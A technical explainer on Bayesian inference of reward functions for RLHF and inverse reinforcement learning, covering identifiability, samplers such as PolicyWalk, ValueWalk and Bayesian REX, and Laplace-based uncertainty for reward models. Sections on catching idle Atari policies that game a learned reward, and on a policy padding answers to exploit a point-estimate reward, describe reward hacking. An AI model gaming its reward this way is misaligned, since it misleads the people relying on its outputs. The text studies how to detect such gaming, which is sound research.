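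Mislabelled pairs also pull on the parameters, and at a reward gap of 3, one wrong label pulls as hard as twenty correct ones. This is appropriate if the model correctly predicts how often people err. If 100 annotators judge the same pair and 73 prefer the first response, the opposing pulls cancel when the predicted frequency $\sigma(d)$ is also 0.73, which is a gap of about 1. Maximum-entropy IRL matches predictions to observations in the same way.

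The step also depends on the second factor in the gradient, the bracketed difference, which in the network's final layer is the distance between its internal representations of the two responses. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that this distance strongly affects the size of the step, even among pairs that the model ranks equally badly. Two solutions to a coding problem that differ by one logical error have similar representations, so they produce a smaller step than a refusal and a harmful answer, whose representations are far apart. The paper's remedy, NormBT, weights each pair inversely to this distance. With base models of two and three billion parameters, Xie and colleagues reported gains of over 5% on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

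Such a reweighting can improve a single reward model, but it changes the meaning of the loss. Giving a pair a weight of 2 has the same effect as recording the verdict twice. A posterior computed from the reweighted loss would therefore be too confident about closely matched pairs, as if several annotators had judged them.

### When one response always wins

If every annotator prefers the fuller answer about the sky, no finite reward gap $d$ maximizes the likelihood of their verdicts. The likelihood of $n$ unanimous verdicts is $\sigma(d)^n$, which keeps rising as $d$ grows. For ten verdicts, it is 93.5% at a gap of 5 and 99.95% at a gap of 10.

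This is the usual situation in preference data, because most pairs are judged only once and a single verdict is necessarily unanimous. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public arena that used the Bradley-Terry model to rank 130 chatbots from 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per chatbot. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in one comparison. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for every response, so a reward model computes scores from features that many responses share.

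If the score is a weighted sum of features, fitting it is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. If some set of weights ranks every training pair correctly, the reward gaps between responses can grow without limit, because doubling those weights always raises the likelihood. A large network can often rank every training pair correctly, and the size of its reward gaps then depends partly on when the developers stop training.

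A prior keeps the estimate finite. Suppose that, before any verdicts, the gap has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The posterior is then highest where

$$
n\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)=\frac{d}{s^2}.
$$

The left side is the upward pull of the verdicts, and the right side is the pull of the prior back towards zero.

| Unanimous verdicts | Maximum likelihood | Posterior peak, $s=1$ | Posterior peak, $s=3$ |
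|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.40 | 1.56 |
| 10 | infinite | 1.63 | 3.28 |
| 100 | infinite | 3.36 | 5.16 |

After ten unanimous verdicts, the narrower prior gives an 84% probability that the next annotator will agree, and the wider prior gives 96%. Unanimous verdicts mostly rule out small reward gaps, so the prior largely determines the size of the estimated gap.

An infinite gap would also make the KL penalty ineffective. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies the reference policy's odds of the winning reply over the losing one by $\exp(d/\beta)$, so as $d$ grows without limit, the losing reply's probability falls to zero, however large $\beta$ is. Sun and colleagues cite a related finding by Azar and colleagues (2023) that direct preference optimisation can overfit when the sampled preferences are deterministic.

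### Rankings of several responses

An annotator who ranks several responses can be described in the same way, as forming one noisy impression of each and sorting them. With Gumbel errors, this gives the Plackett-Luce model. The annotator in effect chooses the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

$$
P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\cdots\succ y_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}} .
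$$

For three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best is ranked first with probability 67%, and the other two are then ranked correctly with probability 73%. The whole ranking is therefore correct with probability 49%.

Developers often split a ranking of four responses into six pairs. Treating those pairs as independent overstates the evidence, because a single mistaken impression of one response affects all three of its comparisons. When the four responses are about equally good, the six pairs appear to contain 57% more information about the rewards than the ranking does. With plenty of data, the best-fitting rewards are the same either way, but a posterior based on the pairs would be about 20% too narrow.

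### What comparisons cannot determine

Even if annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, unlimited comparisons would not fully determine the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the simplest case, that adding any amount $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The amount can vary from prompt to prompt, and it cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards. The two answers about the sky could score 3 and 2, or −40 and −41, with the same choice probabilities.

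This doesn't affect best-of-n sampling or the policy that maximises the RLHF objective, since both depend only on how the replies to one prompt compare. But a developer can't use raw scores to find the prompts that a model answers badly, or use zero as the cutoff for withholding replies. The useful measure of uncertainty is the uncertainty about the gap between two replies' rewards, because the posterior for a single reply's reward includes uncertainty about $c(x)$, which comparisons within that prompt never reduce.

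Sun and colleagues suggest asking annotators to compare replies to different prompts, which would link the scores across prompts. In their experiments, reward models trained this way were better at best-of-n selection, especially when the replies to each prompt were similar in quality. However, the comparisons came from existing reward models, which can score any reply to any prompt. A person may have no stable answer when asked whether an explanation of the sky is better than a recipe for soup.

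Choices also leave the scale of the reward undetermined, because they determine only the product of that scale and the annotators' reliability, $\kappa$. Economists who model choices face the same problem, and Bierlaire sets the scale of the errors to 1 by convention in the lecture slides *Logit with multiple alternatives*. Reward models do the same, so the unit of reward is the size of the annotators' errors.

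Suppose a careful panel prefers the better of two replies 88% of the time and a hurried panel 73%. The inferred reward gap is 2 from the careful panel's data and 1 from the hurried panel's, although the replies are the same. With $\beta=0.5$, training on the careful panel's reward multiplies the odds of the better reply by 55, compared with 7 for the hurried panel's. A value of $\beta$ that works well with one dataset may therefore be far too high or too low for another. The problem is worse if reliability varies by topic, because no single change of scale can correct it. For example, annotators who notice poor layout but often miss mathematical errors will make correctness look less important than it is to them.

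The selection of responses also limits what comparisons can reveal. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r=w\cdot\phi$, each comparison depends only on $w\cdot[\phi(y^+)-\phi(y^-)]$. When every response in the dataset is polite, politeness cancels in every pair, and the data contain no information about its weight. When two features always change together, as length and a related fact did in the answers about the sky, only their combined effect appears. If the fitted gap is 1, any of these weights would explain the data equally well:

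| Weight on length | Weight on related fact | Gap in the data | Gap for a longer reply without the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

More pairs of the same kind won't help to choose between the rows; only the prior can make one more probable than another, as a worked posterior with two correlated features shows. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the source of the rejected responses determines which distinctions the reward model can learn, and lists several possible sources, including the same model, an earlier version of it, an adversarial generator and human writers. Developers who take all their rejected responses from an older, terser model make length and quality correlated in their data.

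Sun and colleagues prove that the inferred gaps converge to the true ones if the true reward is a smooth function of a known numerical description of each response and few of the comparisons are very one-sided. The second condition is needed because one-sided comparisons reveal little about the size of a gap. Mistaking a 50% preference for 51% changes the inferred gap by 0.04, but mistaking 98% for 99% changes it by 0.7. The guarantee is weak for language models, whose representations have thousands of dimensions, because the error bound shrinks more slowly with added comparisons when there are more dimensions.

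### Which ambiguities change the optimal policy?

Some of these ambiguities are harmless, because every reward that fits the data leads to the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* identifies them, assuming unlimited data and a known model of how people produce it. The paper studies sequential decisions, where the reward at each step depends on the state, the action and the next state.

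Many kinds of data cannot distinguish a reward from the same reward after potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. A step into a state with high potential earns a bonus, which is subtracted at the next step. For example, a reward could give a language model ten points for opening with "Certainly" and deduct them at the following word. Over a complete trajectory, the total changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. For a language model, the starting state is the prompt, so this is the same shift as $c(x)$.

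Demonstrations also do not determine how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes. If an action can lead to either of two states, redistribution moves reward between them while keeping the average the same.

| Data | What remains open | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
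| Noisy behaviour, better actions exponentially more likely | Potential shaping, redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at every start; rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of all possible fragments | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Scale; rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, everything except the order and the zero point | Not always |
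| Choices between gambles over trajectories | As for noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, plus scale | Yes |

Comparisons are more informative when the annotator sometimes errs, provided that errors are more frequent on close calls. The error rate then indicates how much better one option is, whereas error-free comparisons reveal only which is better. The size of the difference matters when actions have uncertain results. Suppose three outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0, and an agent can either take the middle one for certain or toss a fair coin between the best and the worst. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so the certain option is better. If the middle outcome were worth 4, the order of the outcomes would be the same, but the gamble would be better.

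The paper cautions that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. Its last column also concerns ordinary optimal policies, which stay the same when all rewards double, unlike a policy trained with a KL penalty.

A reward may also fail when the environment changes. If an action's effects differ between training and deployment, a reward inferred from demonstrations can fit the old data perfectly and still assign that action any average value in the new setting. Plain text generation avoids this problem because adding a token always has the same effect on the text, but a model that calls external tools may not avoid it. Combining different kinds of data can reduce the ambiguity, but most kinds leave similar ambiguities within any one environment, so data from several environments are likely to help more.

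### Is the right order enough?

Best-of-n sampling would choose the same reply from three candidates whether they scored 2, 1 and 0 or 8, 1 and 0. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, and that fitting a Bradley-Terry model is harder than necessary because it must also predict how often people will make each choice. They assume only that annotators are more often right when the gap between the responses' true rewards is larger.

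Their alternative ignores which responses were paired. It labels every chosen response a winner and every rejected response a loser, trains a standard classifier to tell them apart, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward. They compared this with Bradley-Terry in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models again labeled the pairs, with error rates from 5% to 38%. Each trained reward model then selected the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally chose better responses, and their advantage grew as the labels became noisier, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

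These results are striking because the Bradley-Terry model did worse even though the simulated annotators made errors exactly as it assumes. But best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so the test did not measure how well Bradley-Terry estimates the size of the gaps between them. These gaps matter when a policy is trained with a KL penalty. If the reference policy gives three replies equal probability and $\beta=1$, the trained policy produces the best reply 67% of the time with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but 99.9% of the time with rewards of 8, 1 and 0.

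The size of the gaps between rewards also matters when the reward function is uncertain. Suppose two reward functions are equally probable, and one scores reply A at 3 and reply B at 1, while the other scores them at 0 and 1. A has the higher posterior mean, 1.5 to 1. If the first function scored A at 1.2 instead, it would still rank A above B, but B would have the higher posterior mean, 1 to 0.6. Averaging over possible rewards is like evaluating a gamble, so knowing how each function ranks the replies is not enough.

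The probabilities assigned to the reward functions can also be wrong. Suppose two candidate rewards are equally probable at first, one favouring the accurate reply by a gap of 1 and the other favouring the longer reply by the same gap. Annotators judge ten pairs in which the accurate reply is shorter, and they choose the accurate reply seven times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each choice of the accurate reply multiplies the odds of the first candidate by $e$, and each choice of the longer reply divides them by $e$. The final odds are $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, in favour of the first candidate, which leaves about a 2% chance that people want length.

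If these annotators are less reliable, so that a gap of 1 wins only 62% of the time, the correct odds are $e^2$, about 7 to 1, and the chance is 12%. Accuracy is the best guess in both cases, so the error doesn't matter to someone who needs only that guess, but someone who uses the posterior to decide whether to collect more data, or how cautiously to train, would underestimate that chance by a factor of more than six. More verdicts would not correct the error, because the log-odds would keep growing at twice the proper rate. Treating the annotators' reliability as another unknown would fix this example, but not a case where the logistic curve has the wrong shape.

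## How is a posterior over rewards computed?

The last example had only two candidate reward functions, so we could compute its posterior with a little multiplication. An environment with 100 states has 100 unknown rewards, and if each can take ten possible values, there are $10^{100}$ combinations, far too many to list. Researchers instead sample thousands of reward functions from the posterior, or approximate it with a simpler distribution that has a known formula.

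### The likelihood and the prior

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treated each action of an expert as evidence about the expert's reward function. They assumed that the expert tries to maximise total reward and follows a policy that does not change over time. Each observed action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ then counts as a separate piece of evidence, and the likelihood of a reward function $R$ is a product over the observations:

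$$
p(D\mid R)=\prod_i\frac{\exp\big(\kappa\,Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)\big)}{\sum_{a}\exp\big(\kappa\,Q^*(s_i,a;R)\big)} .
$$

Here $Q^*(s,a;R)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, meaning the expected total discounted reward if the expert acts optimally from then on. The coefficient $\kappa$ again measures how reliably the expert picks the best option. Ramachandran and Amir treated the denominator as a constant, but it changes with $R$. Later papers write it out because without it, a reward function could increase its likelihood just by giving more reward to everything.

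The occupant of the two-room flat can reach either room at any time, so the values of the two actions differ only by $\gamma[R(\text{kitchen})-R(\text{study})]$. Suppose the occupant chooses the kitchen five times, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\kappa=1$. The likelihood of those choices is 18% if the rewards are 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the study, and 3% if the rewards are equal. Both reward functions satisfy Ng and Russell's condition, which does not distinguish between them.

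The prior can encode knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states probably have rewards near zero, and a Beta prior when a few goals are worth far more than everything else. For a set of adventure games, they used an Ising prior, which lets the rewards of neighbouring states be correlated. For example, once the player has the treasure, two states that differ only in whether a door is locked have the same reward. This prior produced inferred rewards closer to the true ones than a uniform or Gaussian prior did.

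Ramachandran and Amir also proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the peak of the posterior under a Laplacian prior, provided the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. The algorithm's penalty on non-zero rewards therefore amounts to a prior belief that most rewards are small. They preferred the posterior mean, because the posterior often has several peaks and the highest may not be representative of the whole distribution.

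### PolicyWalk

Their sampler, PolicyWalk, is a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) algorithm. It moves randomly through a grid of candidate reward functions, under rules that make it visit each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Each grid point is a complete list of rewards, and neighbouring points differ by a small step.

1. Start from a random reward function $R$ and compute its optimal policy.
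2. Pick a neighbouring reward function $\tilde R$ at random.
3. Compute the value of every action under $\tilde R$, assuming the current policy from then on. If some action beats the one the policy takes, improve the policy until it is optimal for $\tilde R$.
4. Divide the posterior probability of $\tilde R$ by that of $R$. If the ratio is at least 1, move to $\tilde R$. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio, or else stay at $R$.
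5. Record the current reward function and return to step 2.

The ratio in step 4 requires only the prior and the likelihood, because the unknown constant in Bayes' rule cancels. If the walk in the flat is at rewards of 1 and 0, a proposed move to 0.5 and 0 would lower the likelihood from 18% to 8%. With a uniform prior, the walk accepts this move 47% of the time and always accepts the reverse move. It also moves freely among all pairs with the same gap, such as 1 and 0 or 1.5 and 0.5, so the recorded rewards for each room vary widely even when the gap between them is well known.

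In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect experts, the average of PolicyWalk's samples was closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's estimate and led to policies that lost less reward. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs to approach the posterior grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows. Since the likelihood depends on $\kappa$ times the reward, shrinking the rewards while keeping $\kappa$ fixed amounts to assuming a more careless expert. Raising $\kappa$ to compensate makes the bound in the proof grow exponentially with the number of states. Ramachandran and Amir argue that shrinking the rewards is harmless because the observer can scale them up again afterwards, but this doesn't change the likelihood used to infer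 them.

### Avoiding the planning problem

Every proposal requires the action values under a new reward function, which means working out the best way to behave. Changing one reward can affect decisions far away. If a café opens on one street, for example, a cyclist who likes coffee may revalue every turn that leads towards it. PolicyWalk saves some work by starting from the previous policy, which is usually almost right for a neighbouring reward function, but it is still too slow for large environments. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a single sample for an Atari video game would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor, at which rate 100,000 samples would take over a century.

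Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the calculation. Going from rewards to action values is slow, but going from action values to rewards takes one line of arithmetic:

$$
R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a').
$$

For example, if $\gamma=0.9$, an action worth 10 that leads to a state whose best action is also worth 10 must have a reward of $10-0.9\times10=1$. The ValueWalk sampler therefore proposes a table of action values. It computes the likelihood directly from these values, derives the rewards from them to compute the prior, and multiplies the likelihood by the prior, with a correction for the change of variables. Using a smooth version of the maximum also lets the program compute the posterior's gradient. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses this gradient to propose distant reward functions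 that the sampler still usually accepts.

The table gives the seconds each sampler needed per effective sample, a count that discounts samples too similar to their predecessors.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as the original PolicyWalk. HMC accounts for a factor of 13 of this speedup, and the reversed calculation accounts for the remaining factor of 24. On the smallest grid, statistical tests found no difference between the two samplers' posteriors, as expected if both are correct.

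The posterior on that grid also included an explanation of the expert's behavior that a single best guess would have missed. The expert always headed for a goal square, which had a true reward of 10 and ended the episode. Some samples gave this square a mildly negative reward, but only when other squares had negative rewards too. Under those rewards, the expert would still head for the goal, because ending the episode avoids further negative rewards.

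On three control tasks with continuous states, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, ValueWalk still took between 2 and 19 hours. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) had already introduced AVRIL, which takes one to five minutes on the same tasks. AVRIL uses variational inference, which chooses a convenient family of distributions (here Gaussians) and adjusts its parameters to fit the posterior as closely as possible. One network gives the mean and variance of each reward, and another estimates the action values. Bajgar and colleagues point out that the second network gives only a single estimate of each action value. Because the rewards must agree with those estimates, AVRIL greatly understates the uncertainty about the rewards.

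Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the speed of variational inference but placed a joint Gaussian distribution over the action values. On 100 random grids of 64 states, the 90% intervals from their method, QVIRL, contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 89% for ValueWalk and 52% for AVRIL. QVIRL was less accurate about unlikely rewards. They used each method to choose a policy that would do well in the worst tenth of its posterior. QVIRL's policy averaged 50 points in such cases and ValueWalk's 62, where 100 is the best possible return under the true reward.

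The evidence against AVRIL comes from a group developing rival methods. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the same group, reported that AVRIL's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing new demonstrations. QVIRL also learned to play Pong and Space Invaders from raw screen images, scoring close to IQ-Learn, a strong method that produces only a point estimate. Nobody can run ValueWalk on problems of that size for a reference posterior, so the scores do not show whether QVIRL's uncertainty is accurate on these games.

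### Bayesian REX

Bayesian REX, a method by Brown and colleagues, avoids planning by using ranked demonstrations as evidence. Like T-REX, it applies the Bradley-Terry model to the rankings, so the likelihood depends only on the total reward that a candidate reward function gives each demonstration. A program can compute that total by adding up rewards over a recorded game, without working out how to play.

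Adding up rewards with a large neural network would still be slow if every proposal changed the whole network. Brown and colleagues therefore trained the network first, on 12 demonstrations per game, to compress each short sequence of frames into 64 numbers, $\phi(s)$. The training tasks included predicting the player's action, what comes next and which demonstration ranked higher, as well as estimating the time between two frames and reconstructing the image. They then froze the network and made the reward a weighted sum, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, so that each proposal changes only the weights $w$. The total reward of a demonstration $\tau$ is $w\cdot\Phi_\tau$, where $\Phi_\tau$ is the sum of its features, computed once and stored.

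Each MCMC step moves $w$ slightly at random, rescales it to length one, and accepts or rejects the result. A laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes with 66 preferences, one for each possible pair of 12 demonstrations. Treating these preferences as independent makes the posterior too narrow, as it does for pairs taken from a ranking of replies.

Comparisons also carry less information than good demonstrations. On small grids where planning is easy, Bayesian IRL learned a policy from two optimal demonstrations whose value was 0.04 below the best possible. Bayesian REX was given two ranked random walks, which make one comparison, and its policy was 1.78 below the best possible. With ten or more demonstrations each, the methods performed about equally well, even though Bayesian REX was still learning from random behaviour.

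For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues trained one policy on the posterior mean of the reward and another on the most probable reward under the posterior. The table compares the two policies' average scores with those of T-REX, which finds only the best-fitting reward.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Posterior mean | Posterior peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
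| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,119 | 961 |

(The paper's appendix swaps the last two columns, but its separate evaluations of the Enduro and Space Invaders policies agree with the figures here.) Both policies beat the best demonstration in every game, and the posterior mean beat T-REX in three. The gains over T-REX may have little to do with the posterior, because Bayesian REX also trained its features on tasks that T-REX did not use. The clearest evidence for averaging comes from Enduro, where the mean reward produced a far better policy than the reward at the posterior's peak.

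### Catching policies that game the reward

When the reward is linear, evaluating a finished policy under the whole posterior takes little compute. The program runs the policy 100 times, averages the feature totals, and multiplies the averages by each sampled $w$, which gives a distribution over the policy's expected return. Brown and colleagues used the fifth percentile of this distribution as a lower bound. If the posterior is right, the policy's expected return has a 95% chance of exceeding that bound.

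They tested the bound on policies that do nothing. In several games an idle player can survive until the emulator stops after about 100,000 steps, so a reward function that adds a little for each step gives the idle player a high total. The "trained player" below is the last of four checkpoints from a policy trained on the real game score.

| Game | Policy | Posterior mean return | Lower bound | True score |
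|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Trained player | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained player | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Trained on posterior peak | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout | Idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | Trained player | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | Idle | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the mean return would have favoured the idle policy, but the lower bound showed how uncertain that return was. The idle policy earns a mean of only about 0.001 per step, against 0.019 for the trained player. Over 100,000 frames, both that small reward and a slight uncertainty about it add up to large totals.

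The results for the other two games are less encouraging. In Breakout, the best policy had the worst lower bound, probably because no demonstration had reached the upper bricks. In Seaquest, the idle policy had by far the highest lower bound. Brown and colleagues corrected both errors by adding a few ranked demonstrations. In Breakout, adding one game from each suspect policy raised the good policy's bound to 289.1 and lowered the idle policy's to −13.5. In Seaquest, adding one stretch of idle play lowered the idle policy's bound to −578.2. The correction works well, but only if someone already suspects the policy, and a high lower bound gives no reason to suspect it.

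Simpler measures of uncertainty produced different errors. An ensemble of five T-REX networks correctly ranked the idle policy last in Seaquest, but in Beam Rider its lower bound was worse for the trained player than for a near-beginner. Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of one network, rated the idle policy far above every real player in Breakout and Seaquest.

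Brown and colleagues state that the safety of their bounds depends on the features being good, the random walk having explored the posterior properly, and the rankings being accurate. The first assumption is the hardest to check from the samples. If the 64 frozen features do not record whether a shot hits anything, every sampled reward function ignores hits, so close agreement among the samples does not show that the features are good.

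### A worked example with two features

The calculation is short when the reward is linear and has only two features. Suppose the reward of a reply is $w_q\times\text{quality}+w_\ell\times\text{length}$, where an average reply scores zero on both features. The weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1. An annotator compares ten pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply is one unit higher in quality and one unit longer than the other. The annotator chooses the better, longer reply in eight of the ten pairs.

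The reward gap in every pair is the sum of the weights, $s=w_q+w_\ell$. The difference between the weights, $t=w_q-w_\ell$, never affects a choice. Under the prior, $s$ and $t$ are independent and each has variance 2. The logarithm of the posterior for $s$ is therefore, up to a constant,

$$
8\log\sigma(s)+2\log\sigma(-s)-\frac{s^2}{4}.
$$

The Laplace approximation replaces this posterior with a Gaussian. To find its centre, set the slope to zero:

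$$
8-10\,\sigma(s)-\frac{s}{2}=0 .
$$

The solution is $s\approx1.08$, where $10\,\sigma(s)\approx7.46$ and $s/2\approx0.54$, which add up to 8. The variance is one divided by the curvature at the peak:

$$
\frac{1}{10\,\sigma(s)\,(1-\sigma(s))+\tfrac12}\approx\frac{1}{1.89+0.50}\approx0.42 .
$$

Numerical integration of the exact posterior gives a mean of 1.16 and a variance of 0.45, so the approximation is good even with ten verdicts. It misses only a slight lean towards larger gaps. (For a neural network, the curvature is a matrix with a row for every parameter and needs approximating in turn.)

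The comparisons have cut the variance of $s$ from 2 to 0.42 but left the variance of $t$ at 2. Each weight has a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.78. The correlation between the two weights is −0.65, so if quality matters more, length probably matters less.

A new reply that is moderately good and moderately long, with features (1.5, 1.5), has reward $1.5s$. Another new reply that is of average quality but very long, with features (0, 3), has reward $3w_\ell=1.5s-1.5t$. The two rewards have the same mean because $t$ has a mean of zero, but their variances are $2.25\times0.42$ for the first reply and $2.25\times(0.42+2)$ for the second.

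| Reply (quality, length) | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Fifth percentile | Chance of being worse than an average reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1.62 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 5% |
| (0, 3) | 1.62 | 2.33 | −2.22 | 24% |

A reward model trained to the peak of the posterior would give both replies the same score, 1.62. It would give a higher score, 2.16, to a reply of average quality and length 4, so a policy trained on it could get more reward by padding its answers.

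The point estimate also doesn't show where the tie comes from. The annotator's choices constrain only the sum of the weights, and the prior divides that sum equally because it is the same for both weights. If the prior standard deviation for length were 2 instead of 1, the posterior peak would give length four times the weight of quality. With the same ten choices, the long reply would then score 2.97 and the better one 1.86.

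More comparisons of the same kind would make the point estimate look more trustworthy but leave the long reply's reward uncertain. After 800 wins in 1,000 such comparisons, the standard deviation of the first reply's reward falls to 0.12, while that of the long reply's reward is still 2.12.

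## How is the posterior approximated for a language model, and how accurate is it?

Bayesian REX could sample quickly because its reward had only 64 adjustable weights. A reward model built on a language model may have eight billion, and a sampler that changes them all would have to rerun the whole network over the training data for each proposal. With 62,000 comparisons, the size of one popular public dataset, 100,000 proposals would mean scoring more than twelve billion replies, and sampling eight billion weights would need far more proposals than that. Some samplers reduce this computation by using a small batch of comparisons at each step. But every sample they keep is a full reward model of about 16 gigabytes, and finding the posterior for a new reply's score requires running all of them.

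The Laplace approximation is also impractical for all the weights of a large language model, because a model with eight billion weights would need a covariance matrix with eight billion rows and columns. Researchers therefore either hold most of the weights fixed and approximate the posterior over the rest, or train several reward models and use the differences between their predictions to estimate uncertainty.

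### A Bayesian linear head

The last layer of a reward model converts the network's representation of a reply, a list of $d$ numbers $z$, into a score $r=\theta\cdot z$. If engineers freeze the rest of the network, so that training leaves it unchanged, only the weights $\theta$ are unknown. The calculation with quality and length then carries over to $d$ features. With a normal prior of variance $1/\lambda$ on each weight, the Laplace approximation gives

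$$
H=\lambda I+\sum_i \sigma(g_i)\big(1-\sigma(g_i)\big)\,(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[r(x,y)]=z^\top H^{-1}z,
$$

where $g_i$ is the fitted reward gap in the $i$-th training pair. Each comparison reduces the uncertainty in the direction in which its two replies differ. It counts most when the gap is zero, where the factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ reaches its maximum of ¼.

Computing the variance takes one run of the network and one multiplication by a $d\times d$ matrix, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. The matrix step adds little computation. If $d$ is 4,096, it takes about 17 million multiplications, while a network with seven billion weights needs about seven billion for every token it reads. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti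 and Formentin (2025) applied the method to a head with only about 512 weights, after ordinary training had finished.

The method leaves out all uncertainty about the representation. If $z$ is almost the same for a correct proof and one with a subtle error, the head gives them nearly identical scores and similarly small variances. The 64 frozen Atari features had the same weakness.

The useful quantity is the gap in reward between two replies to the same prompt. Its uncertainty is calculated by replacing $z$ with $z_1-z_2$, and can be much smaller than the uncertainty about either reward. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.45.

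### Laplace over low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a language model by freezing each original weight matrix $W_0$ and training a correction to it, $BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are long, thin matrices. For a $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ matrix and a correction of rank 8, this trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 17 million. A posterior over these adapter weights includes some of the uncertainty about the representation, which a posterior over only a linear head leaves out.

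*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the method, Laplace-LoRA. It starts from adapters that engineers have already trained in the usual way, $\theta_0$, and approximates the posterior by a Gaussian centred there. A change in the adapters changes the reward by roughly the gradient times the change, so the reward of each reply also has a Gaussian distribution. In the notation of *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for such methods,

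$$
\Sigma=(F+\lambda I)^{-1},\qquad \mathrm{Var}[r(x,y)]=J\,\Sigma\,J^\top,
$$

where $F$ measures the curvature of the training loss and $J$ is the gradient of the reply's reward with respect to the adapter weights. For a linear head, $J$ is simply $z$.

Even this reduced problem is too large to solve exactly. Rank-8 adapters on two matrices in each of 32 layers have about four million weights, and their full curvature matrix would take up about 70 terabytes. Laplace-LoRA therefore uses a Kronecker factorisation, which approximates the curvature of each adapter matrix with a product of two smaller matrices. For an adapter of 8 by 4,096, one factor is $8\times8$ and the other is $4{,}096\times4{,}096$. The second is as large as the original weight matrix, so the method stores only a low-rank version of it.

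*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the method is computationally demanding to use because it needs the gradient $J$ for each new input, so every reply takes a backward pass through the network as well as a forward one. The approximation also ignores uncertainty about the frozen weights and other peaks of the posterior, and it assumes that the reward changes linearly with the adapter weights.

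*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns et al., 2024) applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model with 70 million parameters. (The paper prints the covariance with a misplaced minus sign.) A reward model with seven billion parameters replaced human annotators. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the reward improved best-of-n selection. The penalty grew as n increased, as expected if the most heavily optimised replies are the least like the training data. This is indirect evidence about the variances' accuracy, because the experiments did not compare them with the reward model's actual errors.

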